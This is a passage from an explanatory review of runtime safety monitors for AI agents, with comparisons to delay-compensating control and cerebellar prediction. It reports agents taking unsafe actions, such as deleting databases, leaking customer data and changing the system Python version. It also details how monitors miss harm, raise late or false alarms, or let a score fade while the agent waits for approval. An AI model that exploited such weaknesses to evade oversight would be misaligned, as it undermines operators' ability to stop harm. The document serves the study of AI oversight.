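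Even LLMJudge would produce many false alarms. If 8.1% of runs were rogue, as in the benchmark's larger test set, about 40% of LLMJudge's alarms would be false. If one in a thousand were rogue, it would raise about 59 false alarms for each real one.

The three-step window is also generous, because an alarm two steps after an agent has deleted a database still counts as early. Felicia and colleagues chose three steps as roughly the time a human operator or an automatic switch needs to halt the agent after an alarm. At about five seconds a step, typical in the logs Zhu and colleagues studied, an operator would have 15 seconds. Yue needed more than three minutes. A person usually could not halt the agent within 15 seconds, though an automatic switch could.

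The runs were also short, averaging about 13 steps, and the models that wrote them, GPT-4o and Claude 3, are old. Violations in real work may be harder to recognise, particularly when they develop over hundreds of steps.

### The last preventable step

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) records three steps in each unsafe run. The signal is the first step at which the risk is visible, and the boundary is the action that breaks the rules. The last preventable step is the latest point at which an intervention can still prevent the harm. This step is the action that completes the damage, such as sending the data or deleting the files, so a monitor has to block it before it runs.

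They used these marks to train two small language models as monitors, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The training rewarded the models for letting the agent continue before the signal, asking a question between the signal and the boundary, and stopping the agent from the boundary onwards. Gu and colleagues then compared 14 monitors on 4,033 runs from five existing benchmarks. A monitor missed an unsafe run if it didn't intervene by the last preventable step. The results for nine of them were:

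| Monitor | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepSafe, 4 billion | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.0% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75.6% | 51.3% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |

None of the monitors is close to reliable enough to guard an irreversible action alone. Even the large general-purpose models miss about a fifth of the unsafe runs. AgentDoG and ShieldAgent miss few unsafe runs because they interrupt most of the safe ones. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard screen for harmful text, but many of the violations look harmless in isolation. Qwen3Guard eventually flagged 43.7% of the unsafe runs, but only 24.4% in time.

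Gu and colleagues distinguish timely from early intervention. An alarm raised before the risk is visible stops work that might have been harmless. To teach the difference, they added 512 pairs of runs to the training data. The two runs in each pair are identical until the point where one breaks the rules and the other doesn't, so any earlier alarm would stop both.

That preference makes sense for a monitor that can block an action by itself, but less sense for an alarm that calls a person. The smaller StepSafe model first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% of unsafe runs, one step before it in 29.4%, and earlier than that in 19.5%. If every intervention took effect immediately, it would prevent the harm in almost 79% of these runs. That share would fall to about 49% with a delay of one step and below 20% with a delay of two. Someone who can't stop an agent instantly needs earlier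 alarms and has to accept more false ones.

GPT-5.6, a language model, placed the marks, and a second model checked them. The 14 monitors rank almost identically whether the score uses these marks or the benchmarks' original labels, which gives some support to the marks. But the original labels record only whether a run was unsafe, so they can't confirm that each mark is on the right step. StepSafe's training data came from the same labelling method, which may give it an advantage in the timing comparisons. The large models lacked this advantage but still did as well or better overall.

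### Alarms that fade by the clock

A change in the agent's speed alone can also change when a monitor raises an alarm. Modgil studied a monitor that gives a coding agent a "frustration" score. The score rises when actions go badly, then falls back toward a resting level, with the gap halving every 150 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm after every action that leaves the score at 0.7 or above.

Modgil replayed 20 recorded coding runs of 25 to 59 actions each, changing only the time between actions:

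| Seconds between actions | Runs that reached the threshold | Median number of alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 | 0 |

At intervals of up to one second, the alarm went off in every run and stayed on until the end. At 60 seconds, the monitor raised only one alarm across all runs, although the agents' actions were identical.

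A simpler monitor that Modgil also tested shows why. Each error adds 0.15 to its score, up to a maximum of 1, and the score halves every 150 seconds. When actions are 60 seconds apart, the score drops by 24% between them. Even if every action produced an error, it would level off at about 0.62 and never reach the threshold of 0.7. When actions are one second apart, the score drops by less than half a percent between them. Once it has reached its maximum, it takes about 77 actions without an error to fall below the threshold, more than any run contained.

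The CUSUM rule from the numerical example counts actions instead of seconds, and it raised the same alarms at every interval. This doesn't necessarily make it useful, because the agents made errors in 9% to 64% of their actions, while the rule subtracts only 0.1 per action. In most runs the total would tend to keep rising, so a designer would still have to adjust the rule to the agent's normal error rate.

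Modgil discovered the effect because of a mistake. The earlier paper *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) had reported that the monitor became a near-constant alarm. Modgil later found that the replay software had set the time between actions to zero, so the score had never faded.

Modgil timed an agent's actions in five debugging runs. Across 65 intervals, the median time between actions was 1.53 seconds, and 90% of intervals were 2.33 seconds or shorter. At that pace, the monitor would sound its alarm constantly. But the agent used a small, fast model, GPT-5.4 mini, on small software projects. In the first version of the paper, Modgil wrote that real autonomous coding falls firmly within the constant-alarm range, and a correction limits this claim to the tested setup. The correction also cites a companion paper in which a commercial agent with larger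 models acted more slowly. Its sessions were shorter, and the monitor gathered too little evidence for the alarm to get stuck on.

Other measurements also suggest a slower pace. In *Held While Waiting*, Sreenivasa (2026) timed 3,549 steps by customer-service agents. The median wait for the model was about 2.7 seconds, and 90% of waits lasted between 1.7 and 6.5 seconds. In the developers' logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median step had 4.9 seconds of text generation and 0.1 seconds of tool use. The averages were 11.5 and 16.8 seconds because a few steps took very long. Real agents therefore seem to work at speeds where a monitor like Modgil's can go from sounding constantly to staying silent.

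Such a monitor can lose its record of earlier errors while the agent waits for a person. In the same logs, the median wait for the user's next message was 1.4 minutes, and one wait in ten exceeded 20.6 minutes. A score that halves every 150 seconds loses about a third of its value over the median wait and more than 99% over a 20.6-minute wait. An agent that makes a string of errors and then waits that long for approval could resume with a score near zero.

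Modgil also tested an alarm that sounds only when the score rises past 0.7 and can't sound again until the score has fallen below 0.5. It went off at most three times per run at any pace, which fixes the constant alarm at fast speeds but not the silence at slow ones. It also didn't reliably pick the moments when people thought someone should step in. Three trained annotators had agreed on those moments only slightly more than chance would predict. StepShield's annotators agreed well about the first rogue step, probably because each of their runs contained a deliberate violation. There may be no equally clear moment for an alarm when an agent is gradually getting stuck.

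## Cancelling a delay by prediction, in machines and in the brain

A faster alarm shortens the delay but never removes it. An overseer can compensate for part of the remaining delay by predicting the current state of the process and basing corrections on that prediction instead of on the last report. In 1957 the engineer O. J. M. Smith invented a controller that does this automatically.

### The Smith predictor

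The bather in the shower kept adding heat while the earlier additions were still in the pipe. A Smith predictor keeps account of commands whose effects haven't arrived yet. It contains one model of the process without its delay and another of the delay alone. For the shower, it would repeat four steps every second:

1. The fast model adds up how much the bather's adjustments have warmed the water at the tap.
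2. The delay model holds each result back for four seconds, which gives the warming that should have reached the shower head by now.
3. The controller subtracts this delayed prediction from the temperature error the bather actually feels. The difference is whatever the fast model didn't account for.
4. The controller adds the difference to the undelayed prediction and corrects the sum.

Suppose again that the water starts 10 degrees too cold and that each correction is half the error. The first correction adds 5 degrees at the tap. One second later, the water at the shower head is still 10 degrees too cold, but none of the added heat should have arrived yet, so the whole 10 degrees counts as unexplained. Subtracting the 5 degrees already in the pipe leaves an error of 5, so the next correction is 2.5 degrees and the one after that is 1.25.

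The error at the tap halves every second, as it would without a delay, and the water at the shower head follows four seconds behind. After nine seconds it is within half a degree of comfortable. The same strength of correction made the swings grow when the bather reacted only to the felt temperature, and the gentle correction took 17 seconds. As *Reduced-order Smith predictor for state feedback control with guaranteed stability* (2025) describes, the general effect of the design is that the loop behaves as its designer intended for a process without delay, but later.

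The predictor can't cancel the delay for events outside its model. If someone opens a tap elsewhere in the house and the shower water cools by 3 degrees, the bather feels nothing for four seconds. The difference in the third step changes only then, and the correction takes another four seconds to travel down the pipe.

### Why the design fails when errors grow

The shower's error stays the same until someone corrects it. The coding agents' faults multiply, so the Smith predictor fails for them even if its model has exactly the right growth rate.

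Let x be the real number of faulty functions and m the number in the fast model. Both grow at the rate p, and the overseer subtracts every removal from both. The removals therefore cancel out of the mismatch between them, e = x − m, which follows

e′(t) = p e(t)

If the model's initial count of faulty functions is one too low, it will be 2 too low after 20 minutes and 64 too low after two hours, whatever the overseer does.

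The predictor only has access to the mismatch as it was one delay ago, e(t − τ). It adds this to m and corrects until the sum is zero. At that point m equals −e(t − τ), and the real number of faults is

x(t) = e(t) − e(t − τ)

In the shower the mismatch is constant, so the two terms cancel and the error disappears. If errors fade on their own, both terms shrink to zero. But if errors grow, the first term is always larger than the second. With a 30-minute delay, x is about 65% of the current mismatch, and both double every 20 minutes. After two hours, the one function missing from the model has led to about 41 faulty functions, while the controller estimates the error as zero.

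*Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (Cao, Cowan and Freudenberg, 2022) shows that, in general, a Smith predictor can't stabilise a process whose errors grow exponentially, even with an accurate model. The only borderline case the predictor can handle is a process that accumulates its corrections, as the shower does.

### Starting again from the last measurement

The remedy is for the controller to restart the model from each measurement as it arrives and run it forward to the present, using the commands given since the measurement was taken. Any mismatch can then grow over only one delay before the next measurement resets the model.

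For the coding agents, this is simple arithmetic. Suppose a 30-minute-old report lists 40 faulty functions. The overseer removed 30 functions 20 minutes ago and another 30 functions 10 minutes ago, so the report includes neither removal.

| Event | Number at the time | Effect on the number now |
|---|---|---|
| Report, 30 minutes old | 40 | +113 |
| Removal, 20 minutes ago | 30 | −60 |
| Removal, 10 minutes ago | 30 | −42 |
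| Estimate for the present | | 11 |

The reported faults have had one and a half doubling times to multiply. Each function removed 20 minutes ago would have become two by now, so its removal lowers the current number of faults by two. An overseer who relied on the report alone would correct for almost four times as many faults as there are.

If some of the delay comes after the decision, the overseer projects the count forward to the moment when the new correction will take effect. This projection has to include earlier corrections that have not yet taken effect.

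Manitius and Olbrot published this method in 1979 under the name finite spectrum assignment. A loop with a delay has infinitely many patterns in which a disturbance can swing or fade, because its state includes everything still in the pipe. Exact prediction leaves only a finite number, and the designer can choose how fast each one dies away. In the coding example only one is left:

x′(t) = (p − k) x(t)

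The delay no longer appears in the equation, so any gain above the growth rate of 0.035 per minute works, however late the reports are. With a gain of 0.1, the faults halve about every 11 minutes. Without prediction, no gain worked at a delay of 30 minutes.

The delay in a reviewer's queue changes from one request to the next, which the 1979 method doesn't allow for. Since about 2000, control theorists have extended prediction to delays that vary with time, depend on the state of the process or are uncertain, according to the history in *Multi-layer Predictor Feedback Design for Nonlinear Integro-Differential Equations with State-dependent Input Delays* (2026).

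### Faults that no model can extrapolate

The figure of 113 covers only the 40 reported faults and their copies. If an agent made a new kind of mistake after the report, neither the report nor the commands would show it.

Suppose that the agents make one such fresh mistake every ten minutes on average, and that it spreads like the others. With a delay of 30 minutes, the code contains about 5 faulty functions from mistakes too recent to appear in any report. With a delay of an hour there are about 20, and with two hours about 180. An overseer who knows the average rate can add the expected number of faulty functions to the estimate. But fresh mistakes may come in bursts. If the agents make ten just after a report and the delay is 30 minutes, those ten will have become 28 faulty functions by the time the overseer learns of the first.

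Prediction also gives the number of faults without their locations. The overseer would still have to find the faults missing from the report, for instance by searching the code for copies of the listed ones. This problem doesn't arise in the shower, because turning one tap corrects all the water.

Prediction also cannot remove the minimum amplification of measurement errors, e^(pτ), that Leong and Doyle derived. But Cao and colleagues show that the noise does not make the design more complicated. An overseer with noisy reports has to decide how much to trust a surprising report and how much to trust the count the model predicted. In Cao and colleagues' linear model, the best balance is the same for every delay, so the overseer can first estimate the true count at the time the old report describes, then project that estimate forward.

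### How accurate the model has to be

Prediction can cancel arbitrarily long delays only if the model is perfect. *On the robust stabilizability of unstable systems with feedback delay* (Molnar and Insperger, 2016) calculates the effect of model errors for the falling stick, whose tilt φ follows φ″ = aφ. The controller's model has errors in both a and the delay.

For each size of error they looked for a single pair of gains, one for the tilt and one for its speed, that would keep the stick upright in nine cases. In these cases each of the two values in the model was too low, exact or too high. The delay that the controller can bear depends on a, so it is easiest to compare in multiples of 1/√a:

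- Ordinary feedback on the tilt and its speed can bear at most 1.4, or almost 2 with acceleration added.
- A predictor with a perfect model has no limit.
- A predictor whose model errors are below 3% can bear more than 2.2, so it still beats both kinds of ordinary feedback.
- When the errors exceed about 11%, ordinary feedback with acceleration does better than prediction.

An error of about 3% in each value therefore removes most of the advantage, lowering the limit from infinity to roughly 10% above what the best ordinary feedback can achieve.

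Molnar and Insperger also describe a problem with computing the prediction. A controller that acts continuously must keep adding up the effects of all the commands it gave during the delay. If it approximates this sum in small steps, the approximation can make the loop unstable, and smaller steps don't necessarily help. They simulated three settings that would all have been stable with an exact calculation, but when the length of the steps varied by 10%, only one of them settled. A digital controller, which holds each command constant until it issues the next, avoids this problem, though wrong values in its model do as much damage as before. An overseer who sends separate corrections is in much the same position.

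The 3% and 11% apply to the stick. For the coding agents, a simple argument gives a limit that holds at any gain. Suppose the overseer assumes that faults double every 20 minutes, but they really double every 19.5. The reports are two hours old, and the overseer is holding the number of faults steady at 100 by removing about 3.55 a minute. To estimate the present number, the overseer multiplies the reported 100 by 64, for six doublings, and gets 6,400. It then subtracts the removals of the last two hours, each multiplied by the assumed growth since it was made, which come to about 6,460. The estimate is below zero, so the overseer stops removing faults, and the 100 that remain start to multiply.

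The same calculation at other delays gives the fastest real growth that the loop could survive:

| Delay (minutes) | Assumed doubling time (minutes) | Shortest survivable real doubling time (minutes) | Largest underestimate of the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 12.9 | 35% |
| 60 | 20 | 17.5 | 12.5% |
| 120 | 20 | 19.7 | 1.6% |

The last column is e^(−pτ), where p is the assumed rate, so each additional doubling time of delay halves the error the overseer can tolerate. These limits are generous because they assume the overseer knows the delay exactly and can correct with any strength. Still, with a delay of 30 minutes, an overseer with a rough idea of the growth rate has a fair chance of success, while with a delay of two hours they would need to know the rate more precisely than anyone is likely to.

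### Copies of commands

People reach for things accurately even though the brain controls the body through slow senses. Estimates of the time a person needs to correct a movement by sight range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. In a quick reach the hand moves at about a metre per second, so it may be 10 to 30 centimetres past where the person sees it.

The usual explanation is that the brain does something like state prediction. When it sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to other brain areas that contain a forward model. This model computes the limb's next state from its current state and the command. Wolpert, Miall and Kawato (1998), in *Internal models in the cerebellum*, point out that sensory feedback can contribute only towards the end of a fast arm movement. A forward model could supply the missing feedback almost as soon as the command goes out.

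*Is the cerebellum a Smith predictor?* (Miall, Weir and colleagues, 1993) proposed that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that coordinates movement, holds both models in Smith's design. One quickly predicts the sensations each movement will produce. The other delays a copy of that prediction so that the brain can compare it with the real sensations when they arrive. The brain would use this comparison to correct the movement and train the first model. Miall and colleagues thought the cerebellum might hold at least two such predictors, one working in visual coordinates and the other in motor commands.

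Damage to the cerebellum causes ataxia, which makes people's reaches inaccurate and oscillating, their balance poor and their walk staggering. We would expect oscillation if someone corrected their movements using late information, without prediction. When Wolpert and his co-authors simulated an arm controlled by a Smith predictor with an inaccurate forward model, it followed a target badly in ways that resembled ataxia. They acknowledged that nobody yet had direct evidence of a forward model in the cerebellum.

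### Reaching from where the hand used to be

Miall, Christensen and colleagues (2007) ran a more direct test in *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum*. They briefly disturbed the cerebellum with magnetic pulses from a coil against the head. If the cerebellum keeps track of the moving hand, disturbing it should make people act as though the hand were where it had been a little earlier.

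Participants lifted their right index finger from a key and moved it slowly to the right, while goggles blocked their view. Half a second to one and a half seconds later, a tone told them to reach as fast as they could for a target they had seen before, up and to the left. In a random half of the 60 trials, the coil delivered three pulses in the 150 milliseconds after the tone, while the person was preparing to reach.

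Among the 32 people who received the pulses over the right side of the cerebellum, reaches started about 5 degrees clockwise of their usual direction. A person would make this error by aiming from a point to the left of the hand's real position. Miall and colleagues traced each hand's path backwards to find the point from which the direction would have been correct. On average, that point was 4 centimetres back along the path, where the hand had been 138 milliseconds earlier.

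Thirteen people did the task in reverse, so the hand was moving left at the tone. Their reaches turned the other way, and the same calculation gave 134 milliseconds. Nine people held the hand still before the tone, so old information about its position was still accurate, and the direction of their reaches hardly changed.

The remaining conditions were there to rule out side effects, since the pulses are loud and uncomfortable and can make the neck muscles twitch. The effects on accuracy at the end of the reach were as follows:

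| What the researchers did | Participants | Effect on the final error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum, hand moving right | 32 | 1.71 |
| Cerebellum, hand moving left | 13 | 1.88 |
| Cerebellum, hand still | 9 | 0.92 |
| Neck | 11 | 1.12 |
| Hand area of the motor cortex | 20 | 1.23 |
| Posterior parietal cortex | 12 | 1.07 |
| Startling noise | 11 | 1.18 |

Chance differences between two sets of trials would account for about half of the effect in the control conditions. The effect is clearly larger in the two groups with a moving hand and a disturbed cerebellum than in the other groups.

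The most serious complication is that the pulses startled people into reaching 93 milliseconds sooner, when the hand hadn't travelled as far. Miall and colleagues reply that 138 milliseconds is significantly longer than 93, though the statistical margin is modest. Their better argument is that a startling noise made people start almost as early without changing the direction of their reach.

The figure of 138 milliseconds is also inferred from the angle of the reach, and it depends somewhat on where along the reach the angle is measured. Measuring it 150 milliseconds into the movement gives a figure of 161 milliseconds. The researchers could not tell whether the pulses had frozen the brain's estimate of the hand's position or forced the brain to fall back on old sensations. But the error reversed with the direction of movement and was nearly absent when the hand was still, which is hard to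 explain unless the cerebellum helps to keep that estimate up to date.

### Evidence against a Smith predictor in the brain

Any kind of state prediction needs an estimate of the hand's present position, so the 2007 result doesn't single out Smith's design. A standing body falls further the more it leans, and the Smith predictor can't stabilise such a process. Cao and colleagues conclude that it can't explain the cerebellum's part in keeping people upright, whereas a controller that estimates the body's state from delayed measurements can. They also found that slightly rearranging such a controller makes it behave much like a Smith predictor, and warn that it may not be possible to tell the two apart by experiment.

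In Foulkes and Miall's *Adaptation to visual feedback delays* (2000), three groups of six people used a joystick to follow an unpredictable target, and saw the joystick's position either at once or after 200 or 300 milliseconds. Their errors fell with practice, which the paper describes as consistent with a learned model of the delay. Other features of their tracking, such as the rhythm of their corrections, didn't change consistently.

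The rhythm matters because a Smith predictor that has learned the new delay should work as it did before, only later, so people should go back to correcting as often as they did without the delay. A 2006 experiment gave people more time to learn the delay. Seven people practised for an hour a day over five days with a delay of 300 milliseconds, and seven others practised without one. The delay at first increased errors and made corrections less frequent. Practice reduced the errors and the strength of the corrections, but the corrections showed no sign of returning to their original frequency. The researchers, one of whom had helped propose the cerebellar Smith predictor, concluded that people had learned to give better commands in advance and that the data didn't support Smith's design.

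An older theory is that the cerebellum acts as an inverse model, which, unlike a forward model, computes the command that will produce a desired movement. Wolpert and colleagues review recordings from monkeys whose eyes were following a moving scene. The firing of the main output cells in one part of the cerebellum closely matched a combination of the eye's position, speed and acceleration 10 milliseconds later, as one would expect if those cells were issuing the commands. Wolpert and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum contains paired forward and inverse models. Miall and colleagues argue that disturbing an inverse model in the 2007 experiment should also have spoiled reaches that began with the hand still.

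*Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia* notes that in earlier studies, people with cerebellar ataxia corrected unexpected disturbances during a movement about as well as anyone else but couldn't adapt to predictable new demands. If every correction depended on the cerebellum's predictor, one would expect both abilities to suffer. Other brain regions may contribute to prediction. *Corticocerebellar Effective Connectivity During Adapting to vs. Ignoring Delayed Visual Movement Feedback* cites evidence that the posterior parietal cortex takes part in forward modelling. The 2007 experiment found no clear effect there, but Miall and colleagues caution that they may have missed the right spot.

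### Correcting now and then

Some researchers doubt that people need a model of their own delays. People follow a regularly repeating target with almost no lag, as if they were predicting its motion. *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated* argues for a simpler explanation, that they respond to a position extrapolated from the target's visible motion. For irregular targets, position feedback alone was enough to explain their tracking.

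Others point to people's habit of correcting only now and then, which can avoid overshoot without prediction. *Complexity of human response delay in intermittent control* (Suzuki, Lubashevsky and Zgonnikov, 2018) measured how long people wait before they respond. Participants controlled a simulated stick with a computer mouse, and the delay was the time from when they could first act on the stick to their first movement.

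When the stick was invisible at first and might appear on either side, all ten participants in the main experiment responded late, by 0.27 to 0.44 seconds on average. When they could watch it fall until the mouse took effect, eight of the ten had a negative average delay, meaning they started moving before the mouse could affect the stick. The delays also varied widely from trial to trial, and three participants' delays shortened with practice. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that equations with a single fixed delay describe human control poorly.

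People made up for their delay when they could see what was coming, but not when the side was random. The setup encouraged early starts, because moving the mouse too soon had no effect on the stick. Even so, the contrast resembles the one between copies of known faults and fresh mistakes.

Intermittent correction and prediction are also compatible, since a person can wait before acting and still use a forward model to decide how large the correction should be. Success in balancing can't settle how the brain handles the delay either. Cao and colleagues cite a theorem by Mirkin and Raskin that any controller able to stabilise a delayed process has the structure of a state estimator joined to a predictor, but this is a mathematical structure, and the brain needn't contain two separate parts that match it. On the whole, there is good evidence that the brain predicts the state of the body, but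 only weak evidence that it does so in the way Smith proposed.

### What makes the brain's predictions work

The brain has an advantage over most overseers because it issues the commands itself and can copy them at the source. In the coding example, the estimate of 11 faulty functions assumes that both removals worked. If the first one silently failed, the real number is 71.

The limbs that the brain has to model also change slowly, and a person practises with them all day. But Wolpert and colleagues report that people needed several hours to adapt to an extra 200 or 300 milliseconds of delay in a tracking task, far longer than they needed to adapt to a change in how the controls responded. *Learning to stand with sensorimotor delays generalizes across directions* finds that when people learn to balance while a robot delays the effect of their movements, the skill carries over to other directions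 and from the hands to the legs.

Picking up a heavy tool immediately changes how the arm moves, so a model of the unloaded arm gives wrong predictions. Wolpert and colleagues speculate that the brain keeps many forward models for different objects and situations. It would compare their predictions with sensory feedback and give most control to the model that has just been most accurate. Sight and touch could also help it choose a model before the movement starts.

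The brain's predictions depend on a steady supply of new sensations. In the 2007 experiment, the reaches took about 725 milliseconds, long enough for people to correct part of their initial error. A prediction about the arm only has to stay accurate for a few tenths of a second before new sensations can correct it.

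## Monitors that simulate what an agent will do next

An agent's harness can show a tool call to a monitor before running it. The monitor can then predict the result before there is anything to measure, as the brain does with its copy of a motor command. Designers of forward-simulating monitors hope to catch harm that builds up over several steps. In an example from *SafetyDrift* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer records, reads emails that contain personal details, saves them to a working file and then sends the material out. Each step looks reasonable, but together they leak private data.

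### From a proposed action to a verdict

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, describe a monitor for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary windows and menus. Each time the agent proposes an action, the monitor goes through four stages:

1. It takes in the proposed action, a text description of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, its last seven steps and a list of safety rules.
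2. A language model predicts what the action would change on the screen immediately and how it would affect the rest of the task, for example by doing damage that nobody could undo.
3. The same model lists the safety rules that this outcome would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action, which the monitor also checks.

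In one observed case, an agent trying to get a project running changed the version of Python that the whole computer uses. This may get the project working, but it breaks other programs that need the old version, and the repair may mean reinstalling the system. A check of the action alone would probably allow it because it solves the immediate problem. To avoid accumulating errors, SafePred has a language model judge the action's later effects in general terms instead of simulating each step.

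Chen and colleagues tested the monitor with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the simulator. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, the agent followed the safety rules in 99% of tasks, up from 87%, and completed 35%, up from 22%. On WASP, where web pages contain planted malicious instructions, compliance rose from 55% to 98% and completion from 63% to 98%. With HarmonyGuard, a monitor that judges actions without predicting their consequences, compliance was 93% on both.

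The evidence about delayed harm is thinner. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involved it, and the agent broke the rules in just three of them without a monitor, three with HarmonyGuard, and none with SafePred.

SafePred nearly doubled the tokens used per task, from about 133,000 to 248,000. The average time rose from 78.5 to 232.6 (presumably seconds per task), about the same as with HarmonyGuard. A smaller simulator with 8 billion parameters, trained for the purpose, saved little time. It raised compliance on OS-Harm to 94% but left completion almost unchanged.

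### A cheaper simulator

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written forecast with a numerical one. A small language model converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A much smaller network keeps a running summary of the session in the same form and predicts what the summary will be after the action. It uses this prediction to compute two scores, one for whether the action itself would cause harm and one for whether the session is heading towards harm. A high score for immediate harm blocks the action, and a high combined score puts it on hold.

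To train the second score, Lin and colleagues used recorded sessions in which they knew the first harmful step. The target was 1 for that step and the one before it, about 0.5 two steps before the harmful step, and about 0.26 three steps before. The network therefore learns to treat some harmless-looking actions as warnings.

They compared the two monitors on recorded runs from four benchmarks. DreamGuard took 0.025 seconds per call on average.

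| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught, DreamGuard | Safe runs interrupted, DreamGuard | Unsafe runs caught, SafePred | Safe runs interrupted, SafePred | SafePred's time per call (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96% | 4% | 37% | 44% | 7.7 |
| AgentDojo | 77% | 29% | 34% | 5% | 8.0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 74% | 14% | 38% | 1% | 7.3 |
| ASSE-Security | 77% | 10% | 15% | 31% | 19.4 |

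Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard only on runs from SafetyDrift, so the other three rows better indicate how it would perform in a new setting. The SafetyDrift percentages are also consistent with a test of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96% of the unsafe runs in SafetyDrift, but in only 35% of those in ASSE-Security. Many of the attacks in ASSE-Security happen in a single step, which may leave nothing earlier to detect.

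In a live test, the monitors supervised an agent running on GPT-5.1. Of 48 dangerous cases, 9 ended safely without a monitor, 20 with SafePred and 35 with DreamGuard. Of 52 harmless tasks, the agent completed 49 without a monitor, 35 with SafePred and 47 with DreamGuard. With TS-Guard, a monitor that doesn't simulate anything, 32 dangerous cases ended safely and the agent completed 47 harmless tasks. Simulation therefore can't account for most of DreamGuard's advantage over SafePred.

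Both teams found that their own system worked best, and SafePred did far worse in the other team's tests than in its own team's. A more direct test of prediction compared DreamGuard with a version that scored the present state instead of the predicted one. On ASSE-Security, the full version interrupted 10% of safe runs, compared with 25% without prediction, but caught only slightly more unsafe runs.

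### Whether harm is already unavoidable

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) present a related method that estimates from a language model's internal state whether its output will become harmful. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers work out all the states from which an aircraft or car will end in failure.

As a language model writes, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, z. A separate classifier estimates the probability that the text is offensive, and ℓ(z) is 0.5 minus that probability, so a value of zero or below counts as failure. The monitor then needs the lowest value that ℓ will take from now until the text ends:

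V(now) = min(ℓ(now), V(next token))

If V is zero or below, the text is already offensive or will become offensive unless something intervenes. Karnik and Bansal trained a small network to estimate V from z, so during use it can give a warning without generating the rest of the text.

With Llama 2 7B, the monitor recognised 98% of the texts that became offensive and 75% of those that stayed harmless. About 14% of that model's texts on the main test set were offensive, so roughly three in five alarms would be false at those rates. Across the models tested, warnings came 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average, which is enough time for an automatic stop but not for a person to intervene.

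The method treats harm as unavoidable only because it assumes that the model always picks its most likely next token. In normal use, models choose tokens partly at random, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ continuations just five tokens long. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) therefore follows only the most likely branches when it estimates which harmful outputs a model can reach.

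Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the idea to agents' actions. They judge a state by the best future still possible from it, so a state is doomed only if no sequence of actions avoids failure. In one test, an agent has to get a shopping cart under $50 and can remove only five items before checkout. If it has two removals left and can't use them to get the total below $55, failure is unavoidable even though it hasn't bought anything.

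A monitor that only checks whether the next action causes failure raises the alarm too late. In a driving simulation, Pandya and colleagues found that pairing such a monitor with a good recovery strategy barely helped, because the car could no longer avoid the obstacle when the alarm came. A guardrail trained on later consequences reached the goal safely in 77% of runs when it drove, compared with 40% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. But it failed to flag 44% of the actions from which it couldn't recover. Training it also required a reliable simulator, which isn't available for many kinds of agent work.

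A monitor's internal state can also contain more information than its verdict. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) built pairs of runs with identical messages and actions, where only the tool's description made one run unsafe. Three monitoring models did no better than chance at picking the unsafe run, but a simple measurement of their internal states ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. A classifier built on such measurements scored 86 out of 100 across six benchmarks, compared with 62 for the best existing monitor. On benchmarks left out of training, its lead shrank to 66 against 61. The classifier judges only what has already happened. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) estimates the risk of an agent's next step from the agent's internal signals, but finds that their meaning depends on the environment.

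### Advice, veto or no prediction

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) is the most thorough test of predictive monitors. Four models acted as agents in two environments, HarnessAudit (digital office work) and IS-Bench (simulated household tasks). Each agent worked without predictions, with a predictor it could choose to consult (advisory), and with a predictor that checked its actions and could block them (binding). The predictor followed SafePred's method and normally ran on the same model as the agent.

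The office scores measure, from 0 to 100, how well the agent kept to the permitted tools, data and recipients. The household scores are the percentage of tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety.

| Agent | Office, none | Office, advisory | Office, binding | Household, none | Household, advisory | Household, binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
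| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

In the office tasks, binding prediction improved safety by 3 to 10 points for all four models. It reduced the completion score by about 8 points for GLM and 5 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and hardly changed it for the other two. In the household tasks, it clearly helped only Gemini.

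Some of the differences in household scores probably mean little. GPT-5.6 Terra never consulted the predictor there, yet its advisory score was 5.5 points lower than its score without prediction. That drop must come from chance or from having the tool available.

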